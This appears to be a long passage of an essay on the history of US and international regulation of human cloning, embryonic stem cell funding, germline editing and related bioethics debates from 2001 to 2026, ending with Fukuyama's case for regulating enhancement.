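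This was a better slippery-slope argument than most, because Kass explained how allowing research cloning would make a ban on reproductive cloning unenforceable. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, replied during the House debate that this amounted to saying that some people will break the law, and that by the same reasoning Congress should ban petri dishes. Her reply was a little unfair, since Kass's point was that the authorities would not be able to detect the crime. But Britain soon tried the policy he considered unenforceable. Parliament banned reproductive cloning in 2001, the British regulator licensed research cloning from 2004, and no verified cloned child has been born there or anywhere else. This is only a weak test of Kass's argument, since researchers did not obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013.

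Kass argued that patients would lose little, because doctors could probably get the same benefits from stem cells found in children and adults. He was too optimistic about those cells, but he was right that cloning was not the only possible source of tissue matched to a patient. In 2006 and 2007, researchers learned to turn ordinary body cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. Legislators in 2001 could not have known this would happen, and a patient with a fatal disease had good reason not to count on it.

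### The President's Council on Bioethics

On 6 August 2001, Kass and the ethicist Daniel Callahan complained in *The New Republic* that everyone was arguing about federal money for embryonic stem cell research while hardly anyone had noticed a much more momentous choice about cloning (Kass and Callahan 2001). Three days later, President Bush announced his policy on stem cell funding and said he would appoint a council on bioethics chaired by Kass. Bush created the council by executive order on 28 November.

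The council's eighteen members included Fukuyama, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, the geneticist Janet Rowley, the political philosopher Michael Sandel, the conservative legal theorist Robert George and the columnist Charles Krauthammer. Its job was to advise the president, inquire into the moral meaning of new biology and provide a forum for public discussion, but it had no power to regulate. Bush told the members that they need not let "an overriding concern to find consensus" constrain them. This suited Kass, who thought earlier commissions had reduced large moral questions to procedural ones.

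The members took up cloning first. From January to June 2002 they held twelve 90-minute public discussions and heard from scientists, ethicists and experts on foreign regulation. They replaced the terms "reproductive cloning" and "therapeutic cloning" with "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research", partly so that nobody could settle the moral question by choosing a flattering name.

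In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), which the council sent to Bush in July, all 18 members agreed that cloning to produce children was unethical and that federal law should ban it indefinitely, but they split over cloning for research. Ten recommended a four-year moratorium that would bind both privately and federally funded scientists, and seven recommended letting the research proceed under strict regulation. The remaining member took no position, according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002).

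The majority of ten to seven was itself divided. Seven of the ten would have preferred an outright ban on research cloning, and the other three wanted only a moratorium. All ten could support a four-year moratorium because opponents of the research could accept it as a partial victory, while the others saw it as time to think. They also asked for a federal review of embryo research, embryo testing and genetic modification during the four years, hoping that the public could agree on a policy for the whole field.

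Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002) reported that the partial ban disappointed some conservatives, though Nigel Cameron of the Wilberforce Forum, an evangelical group, was more positive and hoped Congress would at least pass the moratorium. The White House continued to ask the Senate to ban all human cloning. A reviewer for the Hoover Institution thought the council's report should also disappoint critics who had expected a religious manifesto, because it carefully presented the case on both sides. The report does give the minority's arguments at length, but the council's design is harder to call neutral, since its chairman had testified for one of the bills a year earlier.

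The dispute over balance became much more heated in February 2004, when the White House dismissed Blackburn and did not reappoint William May, a professor of ethics. Both were among the seven members who had wanted to allow research cloning. The three new members were the neurosurgeon Ben Carson and the political theorists Peter Lawler and Diana Schaub, and critics said their earlier statements suggested they would side with Kass. Blackburn, who later won a Nobel Prize, said the council had given a misleading account of the science of stem cells and ageing, and believed she was dismissed for disagreeing. Kass denied that politics had played any part.

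The changes came too late to affect the cloning report, and several supporters of embryo research remained on the council. But removing two of the seven dissenters, one of them among the council's few laboratory scientists, made it harder to believe that the council would hear the strongest opposing views. Later divided votes would also be weaker evidence about the merits of a question, since the president had chosen who would cast them.

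### The bills in Congress

Dave Weldon, a physician and Republican congressman from Florida, introduced the bill that Kass supported. Its later version, H.R. 2505, would have made creating a cloned human embryo for any purpose a federal crime, in private as well as public laboratories. Offenders would have faced up to ten years in prison and, if they profited, a civil penalty of at least $1 million. The bill would also have banned importing a cloned embryo or "any product derived from such embryo". John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, pointed out that this would prevent Americans from using a cancer drug that foreign scientists had developed from cloned embryos. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 11 on 24 July 2001, according to the *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress*.

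The House debated the bill a week later. Henry Hyde, a former chairman of the committee, echoed Kass closely, warning of a "decisive fork in the road" and of manufacture replacing begetting. James Sensenbrenner, the current chairman, opened the case for the bill by pointing to privately funded scientists and "religious sects" who were preparing to clone a child, and he predicted a market in designer genes. He did not quote any transhumanists. Lofgren had argued that tissue from a cloned embryo would match the patient and avoid rejection. Sensenbrenner later cited Kass's testimony that a clone is not an exact copy of the donor, so the body might reject the tissue anyway.

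James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that banned only reproductive cloning. The House rejected it by 178 to 249, rejected Lofgren's motion to exempt medical treatments by 175 to 251, and passed Weldon's bill by 265 to 162 (Congressional Record, 2001). Brad Sherman, who would soon add superhuman AI to the nanotechnology bill, voted for Greenwood's substitute and against Weldon's bill.

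The two sides largely agreed on reproductive cloning. Both versions would have made it a crime, and 423 of the 427 members who voted on both supported at least one. The four who voted against both were the Democrats Peter DeFazio, William Delahunt and Marcy Kaptur, and the libertarian Republican Ron Paul.

In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Democrat, sponsored the companion to Weldon's bill. Feinstein and Kennedy, joined by the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Arlen Specter, backed a rival bill that would ban reproductive cloning and allow cloning for research under federal rules. Hatch opposed abortion, but he did not think an embryo in a dish had the same moral status as one in the womb. Neither side had the sixty votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and the Senate did not vote on either bill. Weldon's bill died when that Congress ended in late 2002.

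On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced that it had produced the first cloned baby. It never offered proof. *Cloning*, a National Institutes of Health summary of legislation, records that several members of Congress nevertheless introduced new bills soon afterwards. Weldon's H.R. 534 was much like his first bill. Greenwood's alternative would again have banned only reproductive cloning, and only for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

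On 27 February 2003 the House rejected Greenwood's version by 174 to 231, according to the advocacy group Human Life Action, which took the count from the official roll call. The House passed Weldon's version by 241 to 155, according to the Congressional Record. One supporter of Weldon's bill told the House that research cloning would create "human embryo farms" and that a partial ban would be virtually impossible to enforce. Brownback's and Hatch's sides both introduced Senate bills again. Republicans now controlled the Senate, but Brownback still lacked sixty votes and his bill got no further.

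| House vote | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwood's substitute, banning reproductive cloning only | 178–249, rejected | 174–231, rejected |
| Motion to send the bill back to committee | 175–251, rejected | 164–237, rejected |
| Weldon's bill, banning all human cloning | 265–162, passed | 241–155, passed |

Congress failed to ban reproductive cloning, which nearly all its members opposed, because each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Many pro-life members objected that Greenwood's version would give federal approval to research that destroys embryos, while many supporters of the research objected that Weldon's would make promising medicine a crime. Banning only reproductive cloning would also have deprived Weldon's side of its best argument, since that was what frightened the public. A later bill to ban research cloning alone would have been much harder to pass.

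Delay also seemed to carry little risk. Nobody had shown they could clone a person, and the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority to stop anyone who tried. Sensenbrenner thought that authority was unclear and untested, but it gave reluctant members a reason to wait.

A later vote supports this explanation. In June 2007, the Democratic leaders of the House brought up a bill that banned reproductive cloning but left cloning for research legal. They used a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and the bill failed by 204 to 213. ProPublica's *House Vote 439* shows that 182 of the 196 Republicans who voted were against it. They still opposed reproductive cloning, but were unwilling to ban it without also banning cloning for research.

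### State laws

Congress failed to pass a ban, but by the time of Kass's testimony Michigan, Louisiana, California, Rhode Island and Virginia had banned human cloning in some form. Michigan's law covered the creation of cloned embryos and set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10 million fine. California, by contrast, first banned reproductive cloning temporarily, then made the ban permanent in 2002 while explicitly permitting research on cloned embryos.

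Michigan and California could each pass a law because one side was strong enough in each state to win without the other. As a result, a scientist could commit a serious crime in one state by doing work that the other encouraged. Even so, both states banned reproductive cloning for their millions of residents without first having to resolve the national argument about embryos.

### Allies on the left

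Kass said that cloning should not divide left from right, and noted that a pro-choice Democrat had sponsored Michigan's law. Prominent liberals, including the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, had also spoken out against human cloning in the 1970s, according to the Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning*.

The alliance was visible in 2001, when Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored the bill with Weldon. Baptist Press counted 63 Democrats and two independents among the 265 votes for it. Bernie Sanders, the socialist from Vermont, was one of the independents and also voted against Greenwood's narrower ban. Dennis Kucinich, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the House, voted the same way. Outside Congress, Jeremy Rifkin gathered signatures from dozens of progressives in early 2002 for a ban on cloning that included research. Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health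 manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, supported a moratorium on research cloning, partly because it would require large numbers of eggs and women would have to take risky hormones to supply them.

These allies made it harder to call the ban a religious project. Rifkin objected to companies turning life into a commodity, a concern Kass shared, and Norsigian wanted to protect the women who would provide the eggs. People could share either concern without believing that an embryo is a person or that cloning leads to posthumans.

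But the alliance was small and it shrank. In 2003 only 42 Democrats voted for Weldon's bill and 139 voted against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 39*. Absences may explain part of the drop, since 38 members missed the vote. The more basic problem was that the bill dealt with cloned embryos, and while the coalition could agree to oppose the cloning of children, left-wing critics of cloning disagreed about research. Some would accept a moratorium but not a permanent ban, and the Center for Genetics and Society wanted regulation of embryo research, which is closer to what the council's minority recommended.

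### A proposed treaty and the UN declaration

In 2002, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, that relied on the fear of posthumans more than any of the bills did. It would have required member countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm carrying deliberate inheritable changes. Members would also have had to supervise the clinics and laboratories capable of these procedures.

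Annas and his colleagues argued that no scientist, company or single country has the right to alter the human species, because the decision affects everyone. They said anyone who wanted to try should first persuade a body representing all of humanity. The argument is more plausible for large-scale inheritable enhancement than for cloning. A cloned child has a human genome that has already existed once, so a few cloned children would not change the species. One advantage of the draft over Weldon's bill was that it attached the prohibition to pregnancy, so a government could sign it without first deciding what an embryo is.

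In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, and hardly any government objected to the aim. The talks stalled, as Congress had, over cloning for research. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries insisted on a treaty against all human cloning, while Britain, Belgium and others refused to give up research cloning. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter.

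The delegates eventually settled for a declaration instead of a treaty. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Opponents of research cloning read this as a condemnation of every kind of cloning, but a government that thinks research cloning is compatible with human dignity can read it as permission to continue.

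The declaration does not bind anyone, because the Assembly can recommend but cannot make law for its members. The 84 governments that voted for it were fewer than half of the UN's 191 members at the time. Britain voted against it and said it would keep allowing the research. A treaty against reproductive cloning alone would have bound the governments that ratified it, and most of them already supported its aim.

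## The embryo research limits that took effect, 2001 to today

While Congress failed to agree on cloning, several narrower limits on work with human embryos took effect. Most restricted what the federal government would fund or what a federal agency could consider, and left private laboratories free to continue.

The oldest of these limits is the Dickey–Wicker amendment, which Congress passed in January 1996, before Dolly the cloned sheep was born. It forbids federal funding for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. The amendment is a rider, a condition attached to a yearly spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it each year, as it always has.

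The amendment became much more important in 1998, when James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used private money to isolate stem cells from human embryos about five days old. These cells can multiply indefinitely in a dish and turn into any tissue, but extracting them destroys the embryo. In 1999 government lawyers concluded that the amendment restricted research on embryos, but not on cells that someone else had already taken from them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, then invited applications to study cells from embryos that IVF patients no longer needed. According to California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research*, President Bush put this plan on hold shortly after taking office.

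### Bush's funding rule

Bush announced his own rule on 9 August 2001 in his televised *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*, calling the issue "one of the most profound of our time". Federal money could support research on embryonic stem cell lines (populations of cells that descend from one embryo) only if the lines already existed on that day and came from surplus IVF embryos whose donors had consented and received no payment. The rule did not apply to private or state money.

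Bush's 2001 decision to fund research on existing embryonic stem cell lines was in practice more generous than any earlier policy, since NIH had not yet funded any research on human embryonic stem cells. NIH (2001) welcomed the decision and expected many more researchers to enter the field. The National Right to Life Committee opposed government funding even for research on existing lines, but its response, *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos*, praised Bush for protecting the lives he could still protect.

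Bush's stated reason was the moral status of the embryo. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) quoted him as refusing to provide money that would "sanction or encourage further destruction of human embryos". In a radio address two days later, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2001), he said that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made".

The cutoff date in Bush's stem cell funding rule makes sense only if the objection is to encouraging people to destroy more embryos. Bush mentioned *Brave New World* in his televised address, and the anchor who introduced CNN's *President Bush Speaks Out on Stem Cell Research* (2001) used the same phrase, but fear of Huxley's future could not explain the date. A stem cell line derived on 8 August would be as useful to someone who wanted to engineer posthumans as one derived on 10 August.

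Bush had said more than 60 lines existed, but far fewer were usable. Some were frozen and unproven, and others were hard to obtain from their owners. Scientists had also grown the early lines in contact with mouse cells, which made them less suitable for treating patients. In *What Happened to Bioethics?* (2018), Yuval Levin, who had worked for the Kass Council and in Bush's White House, put the number of viable lines at 21. University scientists who wanted to study newer lines with private money had to keep separate equipment and accounts, so that no federal money supported the work.

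### The vetoes and Obama's reversal

Supporters of the research soon had a majority in Congress. Mike Castle, a Delaware Republican, and Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, sponsored a bill to fund research on lines from surplus IVF embryos regardless of when scientists derived them. The House passed it by 238 to 194 in 2005, and the Senate by 63 to 37 in July 2006. Bush vetoed it the next day, the first veto of his presidency. He appeared with families who had adopted other couples' surplus embryos, and said the bill would support taking innocent human life in the hope of helping others. The House voted 235 to 193 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds required.

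In June 2007 Bush vetoed a very similar bill for the same reason. The same day, he ordered NIH to support research into ways to obtain such cells without destroying embryos.

The vetoed bills had almost no connection with a posthuman future. They concerned embryos that clinics would otherwise have discarded, and did not fund cloning or modifying anyone's genes. Bush did not claim that they led to either.

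Barack Obama revoked Bush's rule by executive order on 9 March 2009. He also promised that the government would never open the door to reproductive cloning, which he called profoundly wrong. The guidelines NIH issued that July let it fund research on stem cell lines from surplus IVF embryos, but not on lines from cloned embryos or embryos created for research. Because Congress kept renewing the Dickey–Wicker amendment, scientists still could not use federal money to derive the lines.

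James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked on adult stem cells, sued to stop the new policy. They argued that research on embryonic stem cells could not be separated from the destruction of the embryos, so funding it violated the amendment. A federal judge found this persuasive and halted the funding in August 2010, but an appeals court soon suspended his order and overturned it in 2011. By 2018, according to Levin, 398 stem cell lines were eligible for funding.

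### California pays for the research

On 2 November 2004, the day Americans re-elected Bush, 59 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 71. It authorised the state to borrow $3 billion over about ten years for stem cell research, which would cost roughly $6 billion with interest. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had type 1 diabetes, led the campaign. The measure wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution and set up an institute that would favour work the federal government would not fund. It barred the institute from funding reproductive cloning.

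Three billion dollars over ten years is about $300 million a year, compared with the $88 million that NIH spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008, by Levin's figures. California's money could also go to other kinds of stem cells. Still, the state had more than replaced what Bush withheld, at least for scientists who lived there. Lawsuits by opponents prevented the state from selling most of the bonds until 2007, but California kept the programme, and in 2020 its voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion.

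Some of the opposition came from the left. The Pro-Choice Alliance Against Proposition 71 worried about the women who would supply eggs for research cloning, as Judy Norsigian had. But the supporters could put patients and their parents in front of voters, and they made big promises. Levin quotes John Edwards, the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2004, who promised that people like the paralysed actor Christopher Reeve would "get up out of that wheelchair and walk again" if John Kerry won. Edwards said this at a rally in Iowa that October, the day after Reeve died. Senator Arlen Specter later said the cells had the potential "to conquer all known maladies". These promises were irresponsible and went far beyond anything the scientists had shown.

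### Stem cells without embryos

In August 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that they had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. They began with 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells and used viruses to insert them all into connective-tissue cells. Then they left out one gene at a time to see which were necessary, and eventually narrowed the set to four. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's group each reported doing the same with human cells.

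Biologists call the results induced pluripotent stem cells ("pluripotent" means able to become any tissue of the body). Scientists can make them from a patient's own skin, so the cells match the patient without cloning, eggs or embryos. The early versions had serious drawbacks, because the viruses inserted genes at unpredictable places and one of Yamanaka's four genes can cause cancer. Later methods avoided much of this.

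In Discover's *A Chat With George W. Bush's Conscience*, Kass called the discovery a "home run" and noted that the Council had suggested science might find a way around the ethical impasse. A 2005 Council report described four possible ways to obtain such cells without destroying embryos, including reprogramming ordinary cells, which nobody yet knew how to do.

### Whether the rule delayed research or redirected it

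Irving Weissman, a Stanford biologist, told the Senate in 2004 that people who ban or delay medical research are "directly and morally responsible" for the lives lost as a result. Levin replies that this applies the ethics of a burning building to everyday life. If death itself is an emergency, he argues, then almost any means of fighting it becomes permissible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the hope of a cure settles the question, but it does not remove the harm done by delay. Even someone who thinks Bush's rule was right can want to know how many years it delayed research.

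The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern tried to measure the rule's effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They used citations to track how much research built on the early discoveries about human embryonic stem cells, and compared it with research in fields that the rule did not affect. American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the level they would have expected without the rule. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. After that, scientists who worked at elite universities or had foreign collaborators largely caught up. So the rule probably caused a real but fairly short delay, and it hurt ordinary universities more than elite ones.

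Levin argues that the rule also redirected research for the better. He thinks Bush pushed scientists towards alternatives by refusing to fund new embryonic lines, and that induced pluripotent cells were at least partly a "direct result" of this policy. To show how far the field has moved, he notes that in 2018 NIH expected to spend $266 million on human embryonic stem cells and about 50% more on induced ones. He also says that embryonic research had not grown dramatically after Obama's reversal, which seems wrong on his own figures, since spending on it had tripled in ten years. But the figures do show that many scientists preferred induced cells even when they could have had money for either.

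Levin's claim about causation is much weaker. Yamanaka worked in Japan and had made reprogramming his goal around 2000, before Bush's rule. He did share some of Bush's moral unease: he has described looking at an embryo through a microscope in a friend's clinic, thinking how little separated it from his own daughters, and deciding that there had to be another way. His account suggests that concern for embryos can redirect science, but it is not evidence that an American funding rule did so. Thomson was subject to the rule, and he rejected Levin's interpretation before Levin offered it. In December 2007, he and Alan Leshner, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the breakthrough had come despite the restrictions. Both groups had depended on earlier research with embryonic cells to know what they were trying to make and whether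 they had made it.

In 2018 Levin wrote, fairly, that neither kind of cell had produced the promised miracles and that treatments looked further off than in Bush's time. Embryonic cells have since started to look more useful. In a trial reported in 2025, twelve people with type 1 diabetes received a full dose of insulin-producing cells grown from embryonic stem cells, and a year later ten of them no longer needed to inject insulin. The treatment grew out of work by Douglas Melton of Harvard, who had derived 17 new stem cell lines with private money because NIH could not fund research on them. The trial is small, and the patients need drugs to suppress their immune systems. But if the treatment succeeds, even a two- or three-year delay will have mattered to many people.

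### Patents on human organisms

Dave Weldon, who sponsored the House cloning bill, had more success restricting patents. In 2003 he persuaded the House to add a one-sentence rider to a spending bill, barring the Patent Office from using its funds to issue patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". The rider became law in January 2004, and Congress renewed it each year until September 2011, when the America Invents Act made it a permanent part of patent law.

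Weldon's reason was that nobody should own a human being, a term he meant to include embryos and fetuses. Jeremy Rifkin shared his worry about ownership but also wanted to stop the research. In 1997 he and the biologist Stuart Newman applied for a patent on part-human, part-animal creatures. They hoped either to force a refusal or to win a patent they could use to block such work for twenty years, and the Patent Office rejected the application.

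The Weldon amendment restricted researchers very little. The Patent Office had announced in 1987 that it would not patent human beings, and its director told Congress that the new wording matched existing policy. The biotechnology industry still feared that a court might read "human organism" broadly, so Weldon explained in the Congressional Record that the ban covered embryos themselves but not genes, cells, stem cell lines or methods of creating embryos, including cloning.

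### Fetus farming

In April 2004 the Kass Council published *Reproduction and Responsibility*, a report on how the United States regulates fertility medicine and embryo research. Its members still disagreed about embryos, so they looked for limits they could all accept. Kass told *Discover* that these included proposed bans on starting a pregnancy for any purpose other than the birth of a child, putting human embryos in animals, fertilising a human egg with animal sperm or an animal egg with human sperm, and buying, selling or patenting human life at any stage. He said the Council had worded the proposals carefully to satisfy both its pro-life members and its scientists.

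Congress acted on part of this list in 2006. Republicans Rick Santorum and Sam Brownback sponsored the Fetus Farming Prohibition Act, which makes it a crime to accept tissue from a human fetus knowing that someone started the pregnancy to supply it. It also covers tissue from a human embryo or fetus that has grown in an animal's uterus. Offenders face up to ten years in prison. The Act is narrower than the Council's proposal because it punishes people who acquire the tissue but does not forbid the pregnancy itself.

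No scientist was known to be doing any of this, but the fear had some basis. In 2002 a company had grown cloned cow fetuses for several weeks to obtain kidney tissue. Robert George, a member of the Council, argued in 2005 that because embryonic stem cells tend to form tumours, scientists might come to want more mature cells from a developing fetus. His guess was reasonable at the time, though scientists have since dealt with much of the problem by maturing the cells in a dish.

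The Senate passed the Act 100 to 0 on 18 July 2006, the same day it passed the Castle–DeGette bill, and the House passed the Act 425 to 0. Bush signed the Act and vetoed Castle–DeGette the next day. He said human beings were not a raw material to exploit or a commodity to sell. The unanimous vote is not very surprising, because the Act did not stop anything supporters of embryo research wanted to do, and they could vote for it to show that they accepted some limits.

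Kass told Discover that "a few" of the report's recommendations had become law the year before, and he presumably meant this Act. The magazine concluded that policymakers had mostly not put the Council's recommendations into practice. That seems fair, since Congress never enacted the Council's proposals to ban buying and selling embryos or to stop scientists from keeping embryos for research beyond a limit of 10 to 14 days. American scientists have generally observed a 14-day limit anyway, as a professional guideline.

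### Human–animal hybrids

In his January 2006 State of the Union address, Bush asked Congress to prohibit human–animal hybrids, along with human cloning and the sale of embryos. Brownback had introduced a bill to ban such hybrids in 2005, and he reintroduced it in 2007 and 2009. Mary Landrieu, his Democratic ally on cloning, co-sponsored the later versions. The bill would have banned, among other things, fertilising an animal egg with human sperm, putting a human cell nucleus into an animal egg, and creating an animal with a brain made mostly of human nerve tissue. It allowed the common practice of putting human cells into laboratory mice, as long as the result was not in a banned category.

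The hybrid bill's sponsors came closer to a fear of posthumans than the sponsors of any other measure in this group. They objected in the preamble that hybrids would blur the line between humans and animals and threaten the integrity of the human species, and, more practically, that hybrids might pass animal diseases to people. But they did not quote anyone who wanted to replace humanity. Bush justified the ban in 2006 by calling human life a gift from the Creator that no one should discard, devalue or put up for sale.

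None of the federal bills reached a vote in either chamber. Louisiana passed a law based on Brownback's bill in 2009, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, and Arizona banned hybrids in 2010. Neither state was a major centre for the research.

A funding decision in September 2015 probably affected more scientists. NIH announced that it would not fund experiments that put human stem cells into very early animal embryos while it reconsidered its policy. Some researchers hoped to use such embryos to grow human organs in pigs. NIH was mainly concerned about the animals, especially that human cells might spread to their brains and change how they think. In 2016 it proposed replacing the pause with case-by-case review.

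### The germline rider

In April 2015 scientists at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported that they had edited the genes of human embryos that could not have developed into children. In the United States, any trial that aimed to produce a child from an edited embryo would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that writes the FDA's budget, and that year's spending bill included a rider to stop the agency from granting that permission. The rider became law in December 2015.

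The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The law treats such an application as never received, so the trial cannot begin. The wording accounts for the FDA's approval process, in which a company may begin testing a drug in people thirty days after the agency receives its application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money reviewing these applications, a trial might have started by default.

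Laboratory research is still legal if no one tries to start a pregnancy. In 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon edited human embryos using private money, because the Dickey–Wicker amendment barred federal funding.

Supporters of the rider argued mostly from safety. In its report on the bill, the House Appropriations Committee acknowledged that genetic modification could benefit society, but said that researchers did not understand all the side effects of editing an embryo and that it raised serious ethical problems. The Obama administration, which disagreed with many of the rider's supporters about embryos, had said in May 2015 that altering the germline for clinical use was a line no one should cross "at this time". The rider can't be explained only by a wish to protect embryos from destruction, because scientists in private laboratories can still edit and destroy any number of them.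 It comes closer than any of the other measures to the permanent ban on germline modification that the Center for Genetics and Society had wanted since 2002. But the committee's reasons, uncertainty and safety, could equally support a temporary ban.

The rider has also blocked a treatment that few people would call enhancement. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, that can cause fatal disease in their children. Doctors can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. Any daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children, so the FDA considers the change heritable. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children in 2025. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, created an embryo in the United States by a similar method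 and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where American rules did not apply. She gave birth to a boy in 2016. The following year the FDA told Zhang that he could not legally do such work in the United States.

#### Whether the rider is still in force

Congress has to renew the rider with the FDA's budget, and it is almost certainly in force in late 2026. The agency's last full-year budget is part of *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which took effect on 12 November. The Congressional Western Caucus, a group of House members, lists "retaining the gene editing provision" in its summary of the next year's House bill, which implies that the current law contains the provision.

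That budget ran out at the end of September 2026, but President Trump had already signed a stopgap on 2 September, as Williams (2026) reported in *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*. A stopgap normally carries existing riders forward. The one Congress passed in 2025, for instance, continued spending "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's laws. In November the law firm Akin gave the current stopgap's expiry date as 11 December in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

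The House has already voted to keep the rider for another year. It passed the relevant spending bill on 4 June, according to Heller (2026) in *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with 'modest' cuts*. The vote was 212 to 210, but members disagreed about budget cuts, not embryos. The provision, Section 734 of the bill, is more than ten years old, although FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* suggested that it might be a step towards tighter constraints. The Senate had not passed its own version by November, and Akin expected Democrats to control Congress from January 2027.

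The rider survived the Democratic takeover of the House in 2019. A subcommittee left it out of the draft budget that May, but the full Appropriations Committee restored it a few weeks later with support from both parties. The scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth in China of the first gene-edited babies only six months before, and few members wanted to seem open to the same thing happening in the United States.

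### The embryo-editing companies

Several start-ups now hope to make the rider obsolete. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reported that Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive had considered using edited embryos to start pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). The companies say editing could cost as little as $5,000 if the law changes.

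Origin is doing the research the law allows. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie explained that her scientists take stem cells from donated embryos with disease mutations and test which editing tools correct the mutations. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to drop the rider. The FDA could then judge her application on its merits, though it could still refuse. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that Origin was giving people false hope, and that a mistake made in haste could set back the whole field.

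Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a couple who donated embryos to Origin, illustrate both the appeal of editing and its limits. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel, which can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple have been through several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without the mutation. They found one, but Nicole miscarried. Anne McLaren argued in 1998 that embryo testing makes germline engineering almost pointless for preventing disease. Testing did identify a healthy embryo for the Ezras, but they have had very few to choose from. Editing might give such couples more usable embryos, a real benefit that McLaren underrated, but it would not prevent miscarriages. The Ezras have also invested in Origin, so they aren't disinterested witnesses.

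Critics still use stated aims as an argument against the companies. Katie Hasson, who now runs the Center for Genetics and Society, told NPR that some of the investors are "very open about their vision for the future", which she described as mass-produced, genetically engineered humans. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, said that he did not think the companies were being honest, and that their real business was improving babies. Tie denies this and says she only wants to help people have healthy children.

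The evidence for Hasson's claim is better than it was in 2002, at least for the field as a whole, though it doesn't show what Tie herself intends. Undark reported that some of the roughly 100 participants at a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley discussed engineering smarter and stronger people as well as preventing disease. The physicist Stephen Hsu told them that future historians would see the meeting as marking the time "when humans seized control of their own evolution". Hsu co-founded a company that tests IVF embryos, and other participants were investors and entrepreneurs, so they had far more influence over the technology than the volunteers of the World Transhumanist Association had.

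Her intentions currently make no legal difference, because the rider blocks attempts to prevent bowel cancer as well as attempts to raise a child's IQ. They would matter more if Congress replaced the rider with a rule that allowed some uses and forbade others. The rider has no force abroad. R. Alta Charo, a law professor who has advised governments and companies on such research, told NPR that she was very worried about "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics offer embryo editing in countries with looser rules. Zhang's patient had travelled to Mexico for a different procedure ten years earlier.

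## Fukuyama, "Beyond Therapy" and the case for regulating enhancement

The limits that took effect in the United States mostly concerned embryos. Francis Fukuyama, a member of the Kass Council, was more worried about how biotechnology would affect the rest of society. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that biotechnology could undermine liberal democracy by altering the human nature on which democracy depends, and that governments should therefore regulate it. Besides genetic engineering, he wrote about longer lives and about drugs for mood and behaviour, such as Prozac and Ritalin, which millions of people were already taking.

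### Factor X and equal rights

Fukuyama began by asking why liberal democracies should give the same basic rights to people who differ in strength, intelligence and character. He thought there had to be more than legal grounds for this. A believer can answer that God made everyone in his image, but Fukuyama wanted an answer that a secular state could use. He looked for it in human nature, which he defined as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than upbringing. He argued that if we ignore everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, class or talent, something remains that deserves respect. He called this Factor X, and thought it consisted of reason, language, moral choice, emotion and other capacities working together.

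Fukuyama then argues that biotechnology could change this combination, which earlier rulers could not do. In a 2025 interview about the book, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he told the podcaster Joseph Walker that governments had used labour camps and propaganda to try to make people compliant, and had failed because human nature resisted. A government that could breed the willingness to take risks out of its population might do better.

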